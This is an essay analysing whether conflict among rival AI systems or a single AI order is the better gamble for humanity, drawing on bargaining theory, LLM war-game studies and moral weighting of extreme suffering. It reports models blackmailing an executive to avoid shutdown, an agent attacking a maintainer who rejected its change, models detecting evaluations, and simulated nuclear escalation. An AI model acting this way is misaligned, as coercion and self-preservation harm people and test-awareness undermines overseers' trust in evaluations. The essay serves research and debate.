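In a world where AI systems are in conflict, humans have already lost control or are losing it, so a friendly AI is probably one that its developers only partly succeeded in aligning. It may have no overseers left to consult when a rival threatens the people it cares about.

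## Whether capable AIs would fail to settle their disputes

Carrying out a threat is wasteful for both sides, and so is a war over land or computers. Very capable AIs should foresee this, so one might expect them to reach an agreement that both prefer to conflict.

If capable AIs always settled their disputes, none of them would carry out threats, which are the main source of the worst outcomes in a conflict world. But the AIs would also never cripple each other and leave humans to rebuild, and that possibility is part of what makes a conflict world appealing as a gamble. Humanity would get whatever the AIs agreed to give it, which might be nothing if none of them cared about people.

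### What two rivals save by not fighting

Clifton's 2020 agenda borrows an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two rivals want the same territory, which is useless if divided. Suppose it is worth 100 to each of them, the first would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 20. War is then worth

0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40

to the first and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second.

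Now suppose both sides trust a computer simulation of the war. They run it once and give the whole territory to whichever side wins. The first gets 60 on average and the second gets 40, so each gains the 20 it would have spent on fighting.

If the territory can be divided, they don't need the simulator. Any split that gives the first more than 40 and the second more than 20 is better for both than war, so the first could receive anything between 40 and 80. If each side lost 30 by fighting, the range would widen to between 30 and 90. So the more destructive the weapons are, the more deals both sides should prefer to fighting.

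Advanced AIs might also be much better than governments at making such deals binding. Clifton describes two ways they could do this, neither of which is available to human leaders. An AI could let its rival examine a copy of it until the rival understood what the AI had committed to do. Or the two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

### Why rational agents might fight anyway

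States have always had reasons to avoid the harm war does, but they have fought anyway. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon proposed three explanations that don't depend on anyone being irrational. The two sides may be unable to commit to a peace deal, they may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

Powell's simulated war deals with the third problem but not the first. If the first AI loses the simulation, it gets nothing by honouring the result but could expect 40 from a real war. If the second AI loses, it could expect 20 from a real war. Either loser would do better to fight unless something holds it to the agreement.

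In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni built on Fearon's list. Their taxonomy gives three main causes of costly conflict between rational agents: private information, inability to commit and miscoordination. Clifton believes it covers all but a few implausible cases.

Private information can make it rational to risk a war. Suppose the first AI makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a share of a divisible prize of 100, without knowing whether its rival is weak or strong. As before, war with a weak rival would leave the first AI with 40 and the rival with 20. A strong rival would win 70% of the time, so war would leave the first AI with 10 and the rival with 50. An offer of slightly more than 20 would satisfy only a weak rival, while slightly more than 50 would satisfy either.

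If the first AI thinks its rival is 70% likely to be weak, the low offer is worth about

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59,

and the high offer is worth only about 50. It therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30% chance of war. A strong rival would like to warn it, but a weak one would give the same warning.

Proof of strength would solve this. If strong AIs can prove that they are strong, they will, and everyone will take silence as weakness. But proof might reveal a secret weapon or a vulnerability. Clifton suggests that the AIs could then let copies of themselves inspect each other and send back only the facts needed for a deal. In theory, agents that can disclose information on agreed conditions and make binding commitments always have a peaceful solution available. Real AIs might not be able to do this, because the only way to learn how willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight might be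 to run simulations of it that take a lot of computing power.

Committing to a deal is hardest when power is shifting. Suppose two AIs are disputing a prize worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. The first AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, but its rival is building data centres that will cut this to 20% by next year. War is therefore worth 40 to the first AI now but nothing next year, when the rival could get away with offering it almost nothing. To avoid war now, the rival would promise the first AI half the prize forever, since that leaves the rival with 50 instead of the 20 it expects from war. But once the rival is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise.

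In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that problems like these make war between humans and AIs fairly likely. AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly, and AIs might improve themselves at an accelerating rate. These points also apply to rival AIs. Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs may analyse evidence very differently, which seems less of a problem for two AIs with similar training.

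Goldstein is also concerned with how a war stays limited once it has begun. Human enemies can agree to spare cities or treat prisoners decently because both sides have cities and prisoners. An AI may have no civilians or physical territory, so it has less to gain from such a rule. Two AIs might find limits that suit them both, such as leaving certain computers alone, but they would naturally choose to protect human cities only if both cared about people or depended on them.

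### Commitment races

Miscoordination can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and can bind themselves to any deal. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In Clifton's version, if only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if neither swerves, each loses 10.

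In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to choose between swerving, which loses 1, and crashing, which loses 10. Each driver therefore has a reason to throw the wheel out first, but if both do it at once, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo has called the equivalent among AIs a commitment race, in which each AI has a reason to bind itself to a tough demand, and to a punishment for refusal, before its rivals do.

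Suppose two AIs must divide 100, and each can commit to demanding either 60 or 40. An AI that demands 40 always gets it. If both demand 60, they fight and each gets 10.

| | The other demands 40 | The other demands 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Demand 60 | 60 | 10 |

If x is the chance that the other AI demands 40, demanding 60 is better when

60x + 10(1 − x) > 40,

which means when x is above 60%. An AI that puts the chance at 65% expects 42.5 from demanding 60, so it does. If its rival thinks the same way, they clash, and each gets 10 when it could have had at least 40. Both reasoned correctly from what they believed, but both beliefs were wrong.

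Better forecasts would not remove the danger entirely. Suppose AIs of this kind demand 40 exactly 60% of the time, and all of them know it. Both demands then yield 40 on average, so none of them has a reason to change, and two such AIs still clash in 16% of their disputes.

A more destructive clash would make the AIs more careful. If it left each with −60 instead of 10, demanding 60 would be worthwhile only when x was above 83%, and well-informed AIs would clash in about 3% of disputes. But this caution depends on what the AIs themselves stand to lose. A threatener that loses almost nothing by hurting hostages has little reason to become more careful as the harm to the hostages grows.

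The clash could not happen if one AI saw the other's commitment before making its own, because it would then accept 40 instead of getting 10. But the first to commit would get 60, so both have a reason to commit quickly. Clifton notes that transparency can help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely may spot a doomsday device while it is still being built. But in a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it.

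### Programs that read each other

AIs might be able to make better commitments than rigid demands. *Open-source game theory* studies players that act through computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that a player can then make a conditional commitment to cooperate if it can verify that the other will cooperate too, and not otherwise.

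The classic application is to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and a player who switches to a different program gains nothing because the other program then defects. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of stable outcome a program equilibrium.

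Requiring programs to be exact copies is fragile, since a single harmless difference in the code would end the cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a later approach, in which each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will too. This works for programs that aren't identical, but cooperation can still depend on how the code is written.

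Early attempts to have ordinary programs base their play on each other's code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which any program could read its opponent's code. Analysing the code was so difficult that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

Language models make it easier to interpret an opponent. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs to play repeated games, and some of the programs analysed their opponents' code and adapted to it. Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 read two strategies and worked out whether the first would split a sum evenly or keep it all, given the text of the second.

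The most successful strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it. The one that always took everything came last, just below the one that always shared. This supports the optimists, but cooperating in this game required little sacrifice because, with 60 to divide, receiving one share made up for giving about five.

Glass's tournament also produced a small example of incompatible commitments. One strategy refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters, and another refused to share with anyone who would exploit a generous player. Both rules were meant to protect cooperation, but each strategy broke the other's rule, so they took everything from each other. Glass also points out that when two players each promise to share if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their promises.

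### Bargaining over how to bargain

AIs that bargain through programs that read each other must first choose those programs, and they may do so in a race. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides a dispute between two AIs, Alice and Bob, into two phases. In the first, each chooses the program that will bargain for it. In the second, they state their demands and what they will do if talks fail. They then either reach a deal or lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob, and do whatever they planned for that case, which could mean fighting.

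One of DiGiovanni's examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it demands at least half and fights if Bob refuses. It would settle with a copy of itself but fight a program that insisted on 60%. Because it would take everything from a program known to yield, Bob has a reason to choose a stubborn one. Conditional commitments can therefore recreate the race to commit in another form.

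During the first phase, Alice and Bob can make partial commitments, improve their abilities, or open and close the channels through which they learn about each other. Alice might deliberately close a channel if she wants to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet commit to. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects her to hear about it and give way. If she refuses to listen, he has no reason to make that commitment. DiGiovanni notes that this tactic is risky because Bob might refuse to listen too, and then each would commit without knowing what the other had committed to.

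Game theorists often assume that players reach an equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best response to what the other actually does. DiGiovanni drops this assumption because AIs choosing their first commitments may misjudge each other and get no second try. Without it, the model allows the clash between two AIs that each see a 65% chance that the other will make a low demand. But the model doesn't estimate how often such clashes would happen. It also leaves out private information, groups of more than two AIs and the choices of human developers.

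AIs that understood all this might avoid final commitments. Clifton suggests that if the two sides' demands turn out to be incompatible, they could try another way of bargaining, and then another if necessary. Safe Pareto improvements are a related idea. But both sides would need to adopt such an arrangement before either locked in a demand, and they might disagree about which one to use. A joint successor has the same weakness because, according to DiGiovanni, AIs might have to bargain over its goals.

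### Tools that arrive too late

Clifton gives two reasons why AIs might fight before they learn to make good deals, apart from any permanent limits on what they can prove to each other. First, early AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival, redesign themselves or foresee where a quarrel will lead, so they might be little better than humans at keeping the peace. Second, an AI might know how to build a more transparent successor but not have time to do it, because a rival could gain a decisive advantage in the meantime.

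Clifton notes that if AIs could make commitments and disclose information perfectly, some kinds of conflict might end, but a small improvement in these abilities could increase the damage from conflict. An AI that becomes better at convincing others it will carry out its threats may commit itself to more of them, and some of those threats will still be refused.

The danger is therefore greatest in a period when AIs can do enormous harm but can't yet trust each other. This period might last only weeks if AI improves quickly, but the commitments AIs make during it could last much longer. Today's language models can't inspect each other thoroughly or rewrite themselves to honour a treaty, so experiments on them are better evidence about AIs in such a period than about the mature AIs that optimists have in mind.

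### Simulated wars between language models

The first experiments of this kind, such as Rivera and colleagues' game with eight imaginary countries, date from 2024. Also that year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Researchers have since tested newer models in longer and more varied games.

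In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played games in pairs, each as the leader of a nuclear-armed power. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

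At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, random accidents in the simulation made GPT-5.2's attacks more extreme than it had chosen.

No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear action, which could be anything from a warning to a strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

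The rules partly explain this. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory from the other, in proportion to how much more forceful its action was, and a large enough lead won the game. Because one side's gain was the other's loss and the models had no way to bind themselves to their promises, Payne's games don't test whether AIs would sign a treaty that left both better off. Even so, two copies of GPT-5.2 played one game for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, although one of them was slowly losing.

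Payne's results also show how a mistaken forecast can lead to disaster. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, because it held back and its opponents learned to take advantage. With a deadline, it won six of eight. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign.

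In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a much simpler game, in which agents chose each round whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it alone attacked and worst if only the other did, and mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, 20 each with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
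| --- | --- |
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% |

The three-agent result matters most for a world of many AIs. Adding a third agent would make war more common even if each agent behaved as before, because one more agent could attack. Chupilkin's counts imply that the agents also became more aggressive, with about 62% attacking in the three-agent games compared with 49% in the two-agent games.

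War became universal when the agents knew which round would be the last, because they then had no future cooperation to protect and so had a reason to attack in that round. An agent that expects this has a reason to attack one round earlier, and so on back to the start. Rival AIs might reason the same way if they expected a final struggle for control.

Messages reduced war even though the agents didn't have to keep their word. GPT-5 once proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. Binding promises might reduce war further. But in 79% of the wars that broke out in games with messages, only one side attacked, so some agents were worse off for holding back.

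War rates also differed greatly between models. Across all versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war. Claude Sonnet had no wars in the basic game or the one with messages, but had wars in 30% of its three-agent games and in every game with a known ending.

Models have cooperated more in other games. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested them in one game about sharing a network and another in which firms decide how much to produce. The models tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, though Yao and colleagues say this depends on the instructions and the model. Cooperation between firms usually means producing less and charging customers more, so even a peaceful settlement can be bad for people outside it.

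Threats could still prevent a deal that both sides want. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one agent to use threats while arranging a meeting with another. The agent often got its preferred time, but as many as 44.7% of attempts ended with no meeting, which was worse for both agents.

### Blackmail of humans

Models have also made threats without being told to. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 models harmless business goals at fictional companies, access to private information, and the ability to send emails. In one test, a model learned that a company executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model could try to prevent the shutdown by threatening to reveal the affair.

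According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time in a test scenario, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. These were threats meant to force people to comply, but the scenario gave the models both a motive and the means for blackmail, so the rates don't measure how often a model would seek leverage on its own.

Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. The harm was small, but the agent used it as a besieger would, hurting its target first to make him reconsider.

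Anthropic ran further simulations in summer 2026 with newer models from six developers, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The researchers were looking for serious misbehaviour, so their findings show what these models can do under pressure, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

Some models can now detect such tests. The software developer Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it didn't publish full blackmail results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's responses often mentioned that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the model's behaviour to match what it would do in a real emergency. A low rate of blackmail could mean either that a model is harmless or that it detected the test.

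### From role-play to superhuman agents

A language model loses nothing when its imaginary country falls, and it may act as its character would be expected to. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and the models' training data included a great deal about the Cold War. Payne replies that the three models acted very differently with the same instructions, so role-playing can't explain everything. But all three escalated in most of their games, and role-playing may partly explain that.

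Small changes in the question can also change the answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries, using 76 crisis scenarios and thousands of variations. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers. Most of these were threats, and no model recommended a strike more than 1.9% of the time. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

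These rates are far below those in Payne's games, where a model that held back could lose ground turn after turn. The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the questions. A superhuman AI with settled goals would presumably be more consistent, but it might be consistently aggressive rather than consistently peaceful.

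Whether a model refuses may depend on how the question is worded. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models declined to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear attack, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

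None of the war games let the models examine each other's code, bind themselves to a treaty or build a successor together, which optimists expect superhuman AIs to do. How often current models fight is therefore a poor estimate of how often AIs with those options would fight. The estimate might be too high because the models lacked those options, or too low because their developers trained them to be polite and harmless, which a misaligned AI might not be.

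The experiments are more informative about a weaker claim, that any agent clever enough to see that a war is wasteful will avoid it. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral and that going further risked catastrophe. It then chose a huge escalation, because backing down would teach every rival that pressure worked. A superhuman AI that understood the danger just as well could still face the same problem if it expected to meet other rivals later and had no other way to convince them that it would not give in.

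A better test would let AIs inspect each other and make binding promises, then measure whether more capable AIs reached more deals. It would also have to let them commit at different times and hide what they were doing, since the danger in DiGiovanni's model comes from those conditions. If more capable AIs still settled nearly every dispute, there would be much less reason to expect AIs to carry out their threats.

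## How likely and how bad the worst outcomes would have to be

Conflict between AIs is the better gamble if the extra chance of recovery is greater than k times the extra chance of an outcome worse than extinction. People who accept this condition can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are or how heavily suffering should count.

### What people have estimated

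DiGiovanni wants more people to work on preventing s-risks but concedes that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. Benjamin Hilton (2022), in *S-risks*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guesses that the chance of a future worse than extinction is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction". This is partly why the charity concentrates on extinction. Hilton adds that the chance is hard to know because fewer than 50 people in the world work on s-risks.

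Other writers give higher estimates. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks are about as probable and as severe as extinction risks. In a talk that year introducing s-risks to newcomers, Max Daniel argued that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since not every s-risk is worse than extinction.

Dawn Drescher's post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* contains some of the few published estimates about conflict. Drescher thinks there is about a 90% chance that several AIs become powerful at around the same time, and guesses that an s-risk is 1% to 10% as likely as that outcome. One failure of coordination could start a war, and Drescher thinks a single uncooperative AI could cause it even with 1% of the others' power. Drescher puts the overall chance of an s-risk at 0.1% to 10%.

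These are quick guesses, and Drescher gives no matching figure for a single AI. If a single AI carried no such risk, the difference in h would be 1 to 10 percentage points. A conflict world that raised the chance of recovery by 4 points would then break even at a k between 0.4 and 4.

Even if the worst outcomes are much less likely than extinction, their probability could fall anywhere in a wide range, because estimates of the chance of extinction vary so much. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate, Greg Colbourn said misaligned AI was about 90% likely to wipe out the biosphere this century unless governments stopped its development. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return for the extinction of intelligent life at 1% to 5%. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction at much less than 1%, partly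 because he counted a world of surviving AIs as one where intelligent life continues. If "much less likely" means a tenth as likely, Colbourn's figure would imply a 9% chance of the worst outcomes and MacAskill's would imply 0.1% to 0.5%.

Surveys don't narrow down the probability of outcomes worse than extinction. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, cites a survey in which AI experts gave chances of extinction within five years that ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Other polls group extinction with other disasters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes one that asked researchers a single question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them gave a probability of at least 5%, but a respondent could have been thinking of a painless end, comfortable captivity or endless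 torment. The term p(doom), a person's guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, is also ambiguous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that only some people use it to mean literal extinction, and that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of human extinction is about 25% and the expected death toll is about half of all living people. Most of this comes from AIs that kill people as a by-product of building industry or to secure their power. AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something equally bad to them, add roughly an 8% chance of many deaths. One possible motive is to use people in a threat, which according to the note would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, but there is no separate figure for threats. The note also counts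 as "death" any forced change to a person that they would consider at least as bad as dying, so its 25% for extinction could include some outcomes below zero.

### Why the probability could be low or high

One general reason to expect s-risks to be very improbable, according to DiGiovanni, is that most agents want something other than suffering. Another is the lack of direct evidence for them, since nothing on that scale has ever happened. Redwood Research's note similarly suggests that if an AI that became fixated on humans in training reflected on its goals, it would probably end up wanting something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive. Hilton mentions that people would have strong incentives to prevent such disasters, although these incentives would matter less once humans had lost control.

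A disaster caused by threats also requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose there is a 25% chance that some powerful AI cares about people. If one does, suppose a rival threatens people in 20% of its disputes with that AI, threatens a fate worse than death in 20% of those cases, and carries out 10% of its threats. Each dispute then has a 0.4% chance of ending in a fate worse than death for the people threatened. Because there is only a 25% chance that such an AI exists, the overall risk from a single dispute is 0.1%.

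But the AIs might have many disputes. With the same invented figures, the overall risk rises to about 1% after ten disputes and 8% after a hundred, if the disputes are independent. Two people who agree about every step could still give estimates of the overall risk that differ by a factor of 80, because one expects a quick settlement and the other a long rivalry.

History offers some support for higher estimates. People have kept slaves, tortured prisoners and punished wrongdoers far beyond any practical need. DiGiovanni points out that technology has made some suffering much more common even as human lives improved. Industrialisation made people richer but also made factory farming possible, and the number of land animals killed for meat has risen several-fold since 1970. An AI that could settle space would have far more resources than the people who caused this suffering.

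Much of this evidence raises the estimate for both worlds, though. Factory farming shows how much suffering people will tolerate as a by-product, and that tolerance is a danger under a single indifferent ruler as well as among rivals. The experiments in which narrow training made language models malicious are also relevant to both worlds. Raising h_c and h_u by two points each because of such evidence would give no new reason to prefer either world.

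Strategic incentives do more to distinguish conflict among AI systems from rule by a single power, because a ruler with no rivals can threaten only its own subjects. Not all of these incentives make disaster more likely. In a list of arguments about whether human expansion would be good overall, the Sentience Institute puts threats on the negative side and reasoned cooperation on the positive side. Both matter more when several powerful agents interact.

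### What different moral views imply for k

**Classical utilitarianism** gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, so k depends only on how much of each the two futures contain. If recovery leads to a civilisation that fills the galaxy with happy people, and the bad outcome contains a hundredth as much suffering as that civilisation contains happiness, k is 0.01. A classical utilitarian would then prefer conflict if it raised the chance of recovery by 4 percentage points, however much it also raised the risk of the bad outcome. If the bad outcome contains ten times as much suffering as recovery contains happiness, k is 10.

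This view is attractive because it takes everyone's happiness and suffering seriously, whoever they are and whenever they live. Its main difficulty here is that it recommends extreme gambles. MacAskill imagined a peaceful, happy society that stays within the solar system and lasts five billion years. In Tremlett's symposium, he compared a guarantee of this society with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the same society at 20 times the size. The gamble has twice the expected value, so a classical utilitarian should take it. MacAskill found that choice problematic, but he added that every alternative he knows of has serious problems too.

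Other people **give suffering extra weight** because they think the worst pains are much worse than the greatest joys are good. A weight of 10 makes k ten times as large as it would be for a classical utilitarian. Some people use far larger weights. Drescher would accept one second of extreme suffering for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 1 to 300 million. At that ratio, if the bad outcome held as much suffering as recovery held happiness, the 4-point gain in recovery would justify an extra risk of only about 1 in 7.5 billion.

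The ratio is hard to choose. Drescher says it is highly unstable and changes with the scenario. It also has the startling implication that eight seconds of extreme suffering would cancel out 80 years of extreme bliss. People who only imagine having an illness tend to rate it as worse than people who have it do, so imagining torment may also be a poor guide to how bad it is. But nobody can be sure that people also overestimate harm that is designed to be unbearable.

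**Lexical views** go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Their proponents often argue that one person's pleasure does nothing for someone else who is being tortured. They compare two worlds by how much extreme suffering each is expected to contain, and consider other factors only if the amounts are equal. If the bad outcomes are equally severe in both worlds, any positive difference in h therefore decides the comparison. Suppose conflict raised the chance of recovery from 1% to 99% and the chance of endless torment by one in a trillion. Someone with a lexical view would still reject it because it increases expected extreme suffering.

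The same reasoning can favour conflict. If the probability of the worst outcomes were one in a trillion higher under a unified order than under conflict, a person with a lexical view would have to prefer conflict, even if it ended all hope of recovery.

This sensitivity to tiny probabilities is one objection to lexical views. Another is that they draw a line between extreme suffering and suffering that happiness can outweigh. If pain just above the line always takes priority, preventing one second of it matters more than preventing a million years of pain just below it, though the two pains might feel almost the same.

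**The Asymmetry** is the view that creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Its supporters reason that a miserable being exists and suffers, whereas nobody misses out if a happy being never exists. *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* observes that widely held moral views differ on whether creating happy beings is good but agree that creating miserable ones is bad.

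This makes k depend heavily on whether the AIs create new victims. The value of recovery includes the welfare of the eight billion people already alive, but not that of the happy generations after them. If the bad outcome involves eight trillion new digital minds, each as far below zero as a person in recovery is above it, then k is 1,000. If all the victims were people alive today, k could be close to 1.

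A common objection to the Asymmetry is that it seems to imply people should stop having children, because every generation includes some miserable lives that the happy ones can't offset. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen argues that the Asymmetry doesn't support this conclusion.

Someone might instead **care only about people now alive**. This fits the common view that a disaster is bad because of what it does to particular people, and it excludes digital minds. k then depends on how many people an AI would hold hostage and for how long. Suppose a year of torment is ten times as bad as a good year is good. If every living person suffered for as long as they would have enjoyed recovery, k would be 10. If the AI held only one person in a hundred for that long and the rest died quickly, k would be 0.1.

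Lukas Gloor made the related point in the symposium that many people's hopes for themselves and their families don't require many resources, so MacAskill's modest but happy society would do well if judged by what existing people want. Someone who judges outcomes this way has less reason to risk a tolerable life under AI rule for a much grander future. But this view has the ugly implication that a child born next year into endless torment would count for nothing, while the child's mother would count fully.

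### Where the verdict changes

The table shows how much better the conflict world is than the unified order if conflict raises the chance of recovery by 4 percentage points. A negative number means the unified order is better. As before, recovery is worth 1 and every other outcome except the worst is worth 0.

| k | Worst outcome 0.01 points likelier in conflict | 0.1 points likelier | 1 point likelier | 5 points likelier |
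| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0399 | 0.039 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.96 | −4.96 |
| 1,000 | −0.06 | −0.96 | −9.96 | −49.96 |

Multiplying k by ten has the same effect as multiplying the difference in h by ten. A person who thinks the worst outcomes are very unlikely but gives them enormous weight can therefore agree with someone who thinks they are fairly likely but gives them little weight. If k is 1, conflict is better unless it adds more than 4 points to the risk. If k is 100, the limit is 0.04 points, which is far too small to measure.

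In the most favourable case, conflict is better by about 0.04, which is the most the extra chance of recovery can add, but there is no such limit on how much worse it can be.

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right might be 90% confident that k is 1 and 10% confident that it is 100. Their average k would be 10.9, mostly because of the view they think is probably wrong. If they gave even a small probability to a lexical view, the average would not be finite. Averaging also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing on every view, which is doubtful when one view counts all future generations and another counts only people now alive.

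DiGiovanni thinks moral uncertainty may favour reducing s-risks, since most views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good. An opposing argument is that humanity should first make sure it survives, so that it can think further and correct its mistakes. DiGiovanni answers that humanity would also lose that opportunity if AIs permanently took power. The opposing argument therefore favours conflict only if conflict makes recovery more likely.

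### When nobody knows which world is more dangerous

The table is based on the assumption that conflict makes the worst outcomes more likely. But rivals might use suffering as a weapon, while a single cruel ruler might never lose power, and it is not obvious which danger is greater. If we don't know whether h_c is larger than h_u, the comparison may be inconclusive.

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes a simple kind from a complex one. In a simple case, helping a stranger across the road might change whom the stranger meets and so lead, many years later, to the birth of a tyrant. But it could just as easily prevent such a birth, and Greaves thinks it is reasonable to let these possibilities cancel out. Cluelessness is complex when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them against each other. The comparison between AI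 conflict and a unified AI order is complex in this sense.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose the difference in h could be anything from −1 to +2 percentage points, k is 10, and conflict still adds 4 points to the chance of recovery. The advantage of conflict then runs from 0.14 to −0.16, so neither world is better across the whole range. If k is 1, it runs from 0.05 to 0.02, and conflict is better throughout. A range prevents a verdict only when k is large enough for the uncertainty about h to outweigh the gain in recovery. This is most difficult for someone with a lexical view, because their verdict depends entirely on whether the difference in h is positive or negative.

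DiGiovanni (2025), a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people are unsure which possible future will happen and can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. An expected value that covers only the futures people have thought of could therefore be badly wrong. A later summary of the argument concludes that the expected values of different actions are too imprecise to compare, so impartial concern for everyone affected gives no justified reason to prefer one action to another.

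An AI that cares about people gives its rivals a reason to take those people hostage. This consideration is easy to overlook, and nobody knows how many similar ones remain undiscovered.

DiGiovanni has also described a partial solution. If an action makes one lasting state of the world more likely than another in the near future, an evaluator may not need to trace its every effect over millions of years. The choice between a unified order and a conflict world could be of this kind, at least if conflict also leads to a lasting state. But the evaluator would still need to know which state is more prone to enormous suffering, and people disagree about that.

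In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé propose a method for setting some consequences aside. In one version, a person ignores everyone for whom they can't tell which option is better, and decides based on everyone else. Suppose someone has no idea whether a war between AIs or a unified order would be worse for future digital minds, but is fairly sure that the war would be worse for people alive today. This method would lead them to prefer the unified order.

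Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that bracketing can produce circular rankings, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The version that ignores individuals can also favour an option that is worse than another whatever happens. They argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future.

Critics reply that a person still has to act and should use their best estimate. A commenter on the summary of DiGiovanni's argument holds that probabilities should be single numbers, even when the evidence is poor. If someone thinks the difference in h is as likely to be −1 point as +1 point, their best estimate is zero, so they should prefer conflict for its extra 4 points of recovery, whatever finite value k has.

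DiGiovanni objects that not knowing the direction of unknown effects does not justify treating them as exactly balanced. Learning about one new possibility would change a person's beliefs about the others and upset the balance. The commenter replies that anyone who has such information should revise their estimate in the direction it suggests.

The commenter is right that someone who could stop a war between AIs but can't decide whether to has in practice let it happen. But a best estimate can be very fragile. At a k of 10, changing the estimated difference in h from zero to half a percentage point reverses the conclusion. The 4-point gain in recovery is just as speculative as the difference in h, so it would be inconsistent to treat one as known and the other as unknowable.

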